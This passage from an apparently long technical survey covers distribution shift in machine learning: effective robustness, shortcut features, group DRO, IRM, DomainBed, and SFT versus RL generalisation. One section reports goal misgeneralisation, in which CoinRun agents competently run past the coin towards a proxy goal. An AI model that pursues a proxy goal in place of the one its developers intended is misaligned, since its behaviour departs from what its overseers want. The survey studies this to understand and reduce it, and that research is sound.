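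Effective robustness is harder to interpret for CLIP than for networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy measures those networks on their own source distribution, but CLIP was trained on other data, so ImageNet and ObjectNet are both shifted test sets for it. Part of CLIP's distance from the line that relates the two accuracies for ordinary networks may reflect the advantage those networks have on ImageNet.

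Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on the original CIFAR-10 images and a newly collected set, without training them on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies on the two sets were closer together than those of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training on the original images therefore accounts for part of the usual drop in accuracy on the new ones. The ImageNet-trained networks still did somewhat worse on the new images, so another part comes from those images being harder for current methods. CLIP was only slightly more accurate on the new images than the usual linear trend predicts from its accuracy on the originals, so its large advantage on ObjectNet doesn't carry over to every shift.

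Pretraining on ImageNet before training on the task also had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretrained networks were more accurate under shift but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife camera images, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new camera positions, and that pretraining adds less for satellite images because they are all taken from directly overhead.

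### Size, architecture and training method

Larger networks tend to do better under shift, but they also tend to do better on source data. Dünkel and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in DeiT3, a family of vision transformers in five sizes. They computed a partial correlation, which is the correlation between model size and accuracy under shift after removing what source accuracy predicts. It was −0.358, so at equal source accuracy the larger models did slightly worse, if anything. They conclude that the larger models' robustness is explained by their higher source accuracy, not their number of parameters. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10.

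Five models from one family are weak evidence, however, and the average accuracies that Dünkel and colleagues report look less clear-cut. The smallest and largest DeiT3 models both score 92% on unshifted generated images, but at the strongest shift they score 77% and 81% respectively. If the unshifted generated images count as the source distribution, model size still seems to help a little. The conclusion may therefore depend on which measure of source accuracy one holds fixed.

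The same benchmark suggests that robustness depends on more than training data. ResNet-50 and the middle-sized DeiT3 were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and both classify 91% of unshifted generated images correctly, but their accuracy falls to 72% and 79% respectively under the strongest shifts. The training method also made a large difference. Dünkel and colleagues use a relative error that compares each model's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's. For one transformer design trained on ImageNet, this error was 0.93 with an ordinary supervised method. Pretraining on a much larger labelled dataset reduced it to 0.72, and MoCo v3, a method that first learns from the ImageNet images without their labels, reduced it to 0.67.

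These results measure lost accuracy, not effective robustness, and correcting for source accuracy would shrink some of the differences. The results still make it unwise to conclude from the finding about CLIP's training data that architecture and training method never matter.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Zero-shot CLIP is often less accurate on a particular task than a model trained for it, so developers fine-tune CLIP on labelled examples. Miller and colleagues cite concurrent work that found pretrained models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness during fine-tuning.

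A loss of effective robustness can have different causes. For example, a zero-shot model with 76% source accuracy and 72% accuracy under shift has 14 points of effective robustness, because the line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5 predicts 58%. If fine-tuning raises source accuracy to 85% and leaves accuracy under shift at 72%, the prediction rises to 70% and effective robustness falls to 2 points, but the model is no worse for people who use it on shifted data. It would be worse for them if accuracy under shift also fell to 68%.

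Weight averaging recovers part of what fine-tuning loses. Wortsman and colleagues proposed it for CLIP in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021). They keep the weights from before fine-tuning, w₀, and combine them with the fine-tuned weights, w₁:

w = (1 − a) w₀ + a w₁

Setting a = 0 gives the zero-shot model and a = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between mix their weights into a single network that takes no more compute to run than either. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network, but a fine-tuned network's weights tend to stay close enough to their starting values for the mixture to work. On ImageNet and five related shifts, Wortsman and colleagues improved accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The best value of a may differ between shifts, and a developer without labelled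 deployment data can't find it by testing.

### Where the line breaks or slopes downwards

On Camelyon17, source accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals in the training data, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new one ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation between the two accuracies, and strongly varied training images reduced the spread without eliminating it.

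Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also breaks the linear trend. The reason may be that the line in the Gaussian model requires the shift to scale the variation in the inputs by the same factor in every direction. Natural images vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others, while ordinary pixel noise adds the same amount of variation to each. To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, and the R² of the line rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The theory still can't be used to predict which real shifts will follow a line.

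Models with higher accuracy on the source distribution can even do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. They prove a lower bound on the error under shift for linear classifiers and describe when label noise and nuisance features make this error large.

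Benign overfitting may explain how accuracy under shift can fall as source accuracy rises. Training that fits the data more closely can improve source accuracy by learning more of the signal, while also storing more label noise. That noise can be harmless on the source data but cause errors when the data shifts towards the features that store it. Shortcut features, which predict the label only in the training data, can have a similar effect. Concept shift can produce the same pattern even without label noise, as in the regressions of Nguyen and colleagues, where more training data raised deployment error.

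### From training loss to test loss in language models

Language models have no standard pair of source and shifted test sets, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared losses instead of accuracies. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and measured each one's loss on general text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two losses were related by

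test loss ≈ K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. After subtracting E₁ and E₂ from their respective losses, the results lie on a straight line with slope κ on logarithmic scales, much as accuracies do on the probit scale.

Changing the training text changed the curve relating models' validation loss to their test loss. Model size, the length of text a model can read at once, and the optimiser settings had a negligible effect on this curve. A larger model usually reaches a lower validation loss, but it has about the same test loss as a smaller model that reached the same validation loss on the same data. Replacing Llama's Transformer design with Mamba, which processes text through a running summary instead of comparing every token with earlier ones, also had little effect on the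 curve.

These are losses on the correct answers for models with about 420 million parameters, after training on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training text | Architecture | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
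| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, do far better on exam questions. The Llama models trained on The Pile and C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text (3.32 and 3.29), but the model trained on The Pile has a lower loss on exam questions and a higher one on everyday situations. Models with nearly equal validation loss can therefore have different test losses when their training data differ, and no dataset gave the best results on both tasks.

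A predictable loss also doesn't guarantee useful answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, a Mamba model's loss followed the curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than it did before and still assign even more to a wrong one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models only on next-token prediction and mostly at small scale. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently. They also mention one unconventional method, gradually deepening a network during training, that produced a different curve. Their experiments don't cover post-training.

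### Success on one shifted test set may not carry over to another

If some models were robust in general, a model that was more accurate on one shifted test set than its source accuracy predicted would tend to be so on others too. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with OPT and OLMo2 models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, and tested it repeatedly during training on that dataset and seven others.

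After training on 128 SNLI examples, the best checkpoints of the largest models had these average accuracies (%) over three runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

How robust OPT and OLMo2 appear depends on the test dataset. On MNLI alone, both models seem to have learned the task well enough to handle new data, but on PAWS, OPT does no better than guessing. OPT looks much more robust than OLMo2 on SciTail and less robust on WNLI.

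Boglioni and colleagues then controlled for source accuracy. For each shifted test set, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's accuracy on that set from its source accuracy, and subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. This difference is effective robustness, with a baseline taken from the model's own training run. They then correlated these differences between pairs of test sets. Some correlations were strongly positive and others negative, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. Larger models did not show more consistent correlations.

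These correlations are a narrower measure than the plots of Miller and colleagues. They show whether a model does unusually well on one test set at the same points in training as on another. Random fluctuations between checkpoints would weaken them even if some models were robust in general. The study also covers one task and small fine-tuning sets, and its checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. The table doesn't depend on the correlations, though, and it is enough to show that one shifted test set is a poor basis for a claim about shifted data in general.

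This is consistent with the loss-to-loss curves, which show the improvement that models share as they get better at predicting text in general. Boglioni and colleagues study what remains after removing that shared improvement. A developer could forecast the average benefit of more pretraining fairly well and still not know whether a fine-tuned model will fail on a particular kind of input.

A language model's internal signals may help predict whether its individual answers are correct under shift. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as deciding whether an item's price lies between two limits. They located the internal signals that a model uses to reach correct answers on familiar prompts, then checked whether the same signals still determined the answer after a change of wording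 or currency. Under shift, their best method's average score for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods, which included using the model's own confidence. The method needs no labelled examples from the shifted distribution, but researchers must already have worked out how the model solves the task.

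## Shortcut features and the training methods meant to counter them

Robustness benchmarks measure how much accuracy a model loses under a shift but often don't explain the loss. One common cause is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. Researchers study shortcuts by building datasets with a known misleading cue.

### Birds and backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

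A rule that uses only the background would be right 95% of the time on such data, but wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. A network can start from this rule and memorise the exceptions, which brings its training error to zero. Nothing in the ordinary training loss favours learning to recognise the birds themselves instead.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 until it fitted every training picture. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the test pictures weighted to match the training proportions. They also measured accuracy in four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The lowest, called the worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%.

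An iid test hides the problem because the exceptions are rare. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training distribution, so getting all of them wrong would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points. A random test set of 1,000 pictures would contain about twelve, too few to estimate accuracy on them usefully. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds in their validation and test sets.

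Worst-group error is also an upper bound on deployment error when only the proportions of the groups change, because deployment error is then a weighted average of the group errors. The bound no longer holds if the images within a group change, or if nobody labelled the shortcut.

The same pattern appeared in less artificial data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men, a hair-colour classifier had 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% on its worst group. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. Contradictory sentences there often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", so a model can learn to treat these words as signs of contradiction.

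### Equal test scores, different models

Some shortcuts improve source accuracy even for a perfect learner. One network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph didn't show, so the best predictor on that data has to use the ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, in which some reliance on a shortcut can reduce test loss on the source distribution.

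In many perception tasks, however, the object itself contains enough information to identify it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that failures in such cases often occur because the training pipeline is underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models with equally good held-out accuracy on the source distribution. Only some of these models may work under a given shift, and the iid test provides no basis for choosing between them.

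To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ by about half a point on ordinary images and about 11 points on pixelated ones.

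Pretraining on more data reduced this variation for some shifts but not for others. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on pixelated images, a third of ResNet-50's, and 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

These results are compatible with the linear relationships between source accuracy and accuracy under shift, because those relationships compare models whose source accuracies differ by tens of points. Among copies that differ by a tenth of a point, source accuracy is of little use for predicting accuracy under shift. The variation was much smaller on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions, at 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the larger network. Underspecification therefore affects average accuracy much more under some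 shifts than others.

The same paper's medical example, which is closer to deployment, used ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random initialisation before fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed markedly in reliability on the new one. A hospital with the new camera would have to test both on its own pictures to choose between them.

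### The wrong cue in an agent

Shortcuts can affect the actions of reinforcement learning agents as well as the labels that classifiers assign. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

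In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts competently in a new environment but earns little reward, and it behaves as if it were optimising a different reward. Behaviour formally counts as optimising a reward if it is more probable for a policy that optimises some reward than for an arbitrary policy, so the test does not establish what the agent wants. An agent that got stuck or died would instead show a capability failure.

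"Go right" and "reach the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, much as the background usually matched the bird in Waterbirds, so even a correct reward function could not distinguish the two goals. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Training had not determined whether the agent should follow colour or shape, and it went to the gem 89% of the time.

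A useful intermediate step can also become a misleading cue. In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

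More varied training reduced the problem in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The maze agents were harder to correct. When Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in one corner and then gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, the agents relied on location until the area was quite large.

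A later method leaves the training levels unchanged. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to collect the coin after it continued training in the test levels without any reward information there. Unlike changes to the training levels, this method requires access to the deployment environment before anyone relies on the agent.

### Does size make shortcuts worse?

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while giving each group the same total weight in training. Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for a model with 90 random features and at least 42.4% for the models that fitted all the training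 data.

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require little memorisation. One of their simulations has 3,000 examples, and the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of them. The genuine features are noisy, so even the best rule based on them gets about 16% wrong. To fit all the data, a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise about 300 exceptions, while one that relies on the genuine features has to memorise about 480. If the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, it would leave 1,500 exceptions, and in that case they found that larger models did better on the worst group too.

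For a linear model, they proved that this preference can cause high worst-group error. The minimum-norm fit stores each memorised example in noise features, so memorising fewer examples gives smaller weights. With a strong enough shortcut and enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, whereas a model without noise features can keep it below a quarter. Reweighting doesn't help the large model because, as with importance weighting, the example weights stop mattering once the model fits every training example.

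Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding data helped. They randomly removed examples from CelebA until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the dataset. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on the full dataset. The two networks had about the same average error. When trained on the subset, larger networks did better than smaller ones on both measures. The harm therefore came from the combination of size and an unbalanced training set.

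Results with pretrained models are more favourable to size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham and colleagues studied ordinary training without group weights and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. For pretrained models, size consistently helped on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This doesn't contradict the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, in which reweighting improved worst-group error in small models and larger models lost that improvement. Without reweighting, worst-group error was poor at every size.

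Pretraining seems to help a model learn from exceptions to a shortcut instead of merely memorising them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu and colleagues (2020) traced the robustness of pretrained models to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When such examples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch, so pretraining can't replace them.

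### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average training loss with the loss of the group on which the model currently does worst:

minimise, over models, max over groups g of (average training loss in g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each step, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so training concentrates on the groups with high loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for inputs in deployment.

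Group DRO fails when a network can fit all its training data, because the highest loss of any group is then zero too. In 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO with standard settings reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised it to 86.7%. Under ordinary training, the same penalty slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, because a model that can't fit all the data fits the smallest group poorly. Group DRO shifts those errors to other groups.

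They improved the method further by allowing for the larger generalisation gap of small groups. They added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they chose on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.027 to the loss of a group a hundred times larger. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

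Last-layer retraining requires fewer group labels. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network in the ordinary way, then froze everything except its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction. They fitted a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. This could not have worked if the network had learned only the background. The method's success suggests that ordinary training also learns useful features of the birds, and that the original last layer gives those features too little weight.

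The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent. The first three rows come from one comparison by Sagawa and colleagues in 2019. The last comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose own ordinarily trained network started at about 75% on Waterbirds.

| Method | Group labels needed for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 64 | 48 | 66 |
| Equal weight for each group | Every training example | 88 | 83 | 65 |
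| Group DRO | Every training example | 91 | 89 | 78 |
| Last-layer retraining | A small held-out set | 93 | 88 | 75 |

These are large gains, but the researchers also used group labels to choose the settings, and they knew in advance which shortcut to look for. Sagawa and colleagues partly tested the need for this advance knowledge on CelebA and found that approximate knowledge of the shortcut can be enough for a large gain. They replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

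### Looking for relations that stay the same

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It aims to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. The method needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a label recording which environment each example came from, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut.

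Their main test used coloured handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is 5 or more. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment, so a rule based on colour is about 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

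The practical version of IRM minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(s·f) with respect to s, at s = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e, f is the model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If making all predictions slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the penalty applies. Colour deserves 90% confidence in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single level of confidence suits both. Shape deserves 75% in each and incurs no penalty.

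Ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy in the test environment, and IRM reached about 67%. A network given the digits in grey reached 73%. IRM was less accurate than ordinary training in the training environments, because a model that stops using colour loses accuracy there.

The guarantee for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) depends on having enough varied environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that even in a linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions of shortcut features. For nonlinear models, it can fail badly when the test data differ enough from the training data. A relation may also stay constant across all the hospitals in the training data and change at a new one.

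Collecting broader data can remove a shortcut without the penalty or the group labels, as the CoinRun experiments show, but only if the new data break the misleading correlation. Adding ten thousand more photographs of waterbirds on lakes would not break it. Data augmentation must also break the correlation. Randomly changing the colours of the digits would do so, but someone has to know that colour is irrelevant.

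### DomainBed and its critics

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether the specialised methods still help when ordinary training is tuned just as carefully. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each method trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. Every method had the same network design and the same budget for trying different settings. On average, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point of accuracy.

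Part of the explanation is how researchers had chosen their settings. A developer wouldn't know the accuracy on the left-out domain, but choosing settings with held-out data from the training domains may select for the shortcut. On the coloured digits, for example, a model that uses colour scores 85% on validation data from the training environments, while one that uses shape scores at most 75%. In DomainBed, IRM's advantage on this task almost vanished when settings were chosen with such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

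Some later methods improved on ordinary training. In *SWAD*, Cha and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's weights over many steps of a training run and reported an average gain of 1.6 points over the best earlier results on five of the datasets. But weight averaging doesn't use domain labels or look for invariant relations, so its success doesn't support the theory behind IRM.

A more fundamental objection is that many of these benchmarks don't test reliance on shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test can show the benefit of removing a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to the label changes enough to make using the shortcut worse than ignoring it. Suppose the background agrees with the bird in 95% of training pictures and 80% of test pictures. A model that uses the background will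 lose some accuracy, but it may still beat one that ignores the background, because the background still helps predict the bird. If the agreement fell to 20%, the model that ignores the background would probably do better.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a test can detect harmful reliance on shortcut features. Under those conditions, source accuracy and accuracy under shift should not have a strong positive correlation, but on most popular benchmarks they do. This is a good reason not to treat DomainBed's results as proof that the specialised methods are useless. Defenders of those methods still have to show that harmful reversals are common outside datasets that researchers built to contain them.

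Pretraining also complicates the comparison. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) divided DomainBed's test images by how well a pretrained model already matched them to their class names. Recent methods did well on the well-matched images, but every method struggled on the rest. Much of the apparent progress since 2020 may therefore come from better pretrained models. The DomainBed averages greatly understate the case for group DRO or last-layer retraining when developers know the shortcut and can label it.

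### Language models and the proposal to use agents

Language models also rely on shortcuts. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list negation words, word overlap between two sentences, the usual position of an answer in a passage, and writing style. In arithmetic, a model may use memorised rules of thumb instead of a general procedure.

Most of the evidence that specialised training removes such shortcuts comes from small models with a fixed set of answers. The MultiNLI results above are for BERT, fine-tuned to choose among three labels. Group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy by 11 points, while weighting the groups equally lowered it slightly. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of groups, and neither its training text nor its users' requests are labelled for misleading cues.

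Developers have also used group DRO at a larger scale to choose how much training text to take from each source. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie and colleagues treated sources such as Wikipedia and computer code as the groups. They trained a model with 280 million parameters by group DRO, recorded how much weight each source received, and used those proportions to train an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on downstream tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the dataset's default proportions. This gain is substantial, but it came from a better mixture of training text and doesn't show that the larger model relied less on shortcuts.

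Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that changing the model is often the wrong response to a shift. Adjusting the weights cannot supply a fact that is in neither the training data nor the data available for the adjustment, and some exact calculations are better done with a calculator. They call the set of inputs that a model can handle after any feasible adjustment its "parameter coverage ceiling", and point out that search, tools and referral to a person can allow the whole system to handle inputs outside this set.

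Under one narrow definition, an agentic system must diagnose how an input differs from the training data, choose among several responses, use an outside resource, and check the result, starting again if the check fails. At least one of the available responses must update the model or its prompt. A system that always searches before answering doesn't qualify because it makes no choice.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition on extended coverage is tautological, and it adds little to their argument. A system with extra resources can do at least as much as one without them. Whether it chooses the right resource is an empirical question, and the paper reports no experiments of its own. They cite larger gains from self-checking on harder inputs as support, but hard inputs aren't necessarily out-of-distribution. They also concede that agents can fail in new ways, such as retrieving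 the wrong document or compounding errors over several steps, and that training methods such as IRM and group DRO do things that an agent can't do at the time of use.

The proposal is persuasive for missing facts and exact arithmetic, but much less so for shortcuts. When a model relies on the background to recognise a bird, the picture already contains the information it needs, and the model may be confident in the wrong answer. It would have to detect the error before looking anything up, and the step that flags unusual inputs can rely on shortcuts too. An independent check could still catch the error if it doesn't use the same cue.

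## Overfitting and transfer in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model that reads its pretraining text only once has almost no generalisation gap. Overfitting becomes a greater risk in post-training, because developers fine-tune on much smaller datasets and often go through them several times. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward on the training tasks, and if those tasks are narrow, the behaviour may fail elsewhere.

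A model with 14 billion parameters has ample room to memorise one of the fine-tuning sets described below, whereas in compute-optimal pretraining it could store only a small share of its text. The set contains 20,480 worked solutions to maths problems, each at most 16,384 tokens long, or at most 336 million tokens in total. At 2.9 bits per token, storing them word for word would take at most about 1 billion bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives this one a capacity of about 50 billion bits.

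### What each method optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt x and a written answer y. It minimises

−average over (x, y) of Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. This is the pretraining loss applied to answers only. Every example counts, including those whose answers the model could never have found by itself.

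Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no written solutions. The model writes the answers, and training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π

Here r is the reward, π₀ is the model before RL, and the second term penalises drift from π₀. RL trains the model on its own output, so it learns to continue from the kind of partial answers it will produce in use, whereas in SFT it always continues from text it did not generate.

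RL also learns from fewer of its prompts. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets the weight

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the weight A is about 1.7 for each of those two and −0.6 for each of the others. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. GRPO therefore gives no weight to prompts that are too easy or too hard for the model, as Lu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026).

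### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In the first, the model receives four playing cards and has to combine their values arithmetically to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows written directions through real streets. It answers with compass directions in training and with turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

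Chu et al. also changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. The scores below are percentages under each shift, counted per step for navigation with new directions.

| Task and shift | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
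| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The training rule never varied, so a model could do well without using the part of the prompt that stated it. The SFT model apparently learned this shortcut. Its step accuracy of 1.3% is worse than random turns would give, which suggests that it kept naming compass directions. But RL training also used a single rule, so its advantage must have another source, which may be that RL changed the model less.

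The slogan is stronger than the results support. After RL, the model still failed about 85% of the card problems with new values. The gain from RL also depended on a checker that reported errors and let the model try again. On the text version, RL with ten rounds of checking improved accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points, but RL with one round improved it by only 0.5. On cards shown as images, SFT did worse than RL even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this, so overfitting can't fully explain SFT's worse performance.

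RL also needed a suitable starting point. Without any SFT, the base model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no reward, and every run failed. RL couldn't restore performance under the new rule when Chu and colleagues started it from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

### How many passes over the data

Some of SFT's apparent failure to transfer comes from stopping training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 maths solutions. A larger model had written the solutions, including its trial and error, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had gained little in other subjects and had become worse at following instructions, which matched earlier reports that SFT doesn't transfer. With further passes,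 scores on several of the other tests fell, then recovered, and were above their starting level after eight passes.

For a fixed number of training steps, repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave scores of 61.7% on AIME24 (competition maths) and 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 48.0% and 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers combined sixteen passes with a high learning rate that never decreased, and scores then dropped on both maths and other tests.

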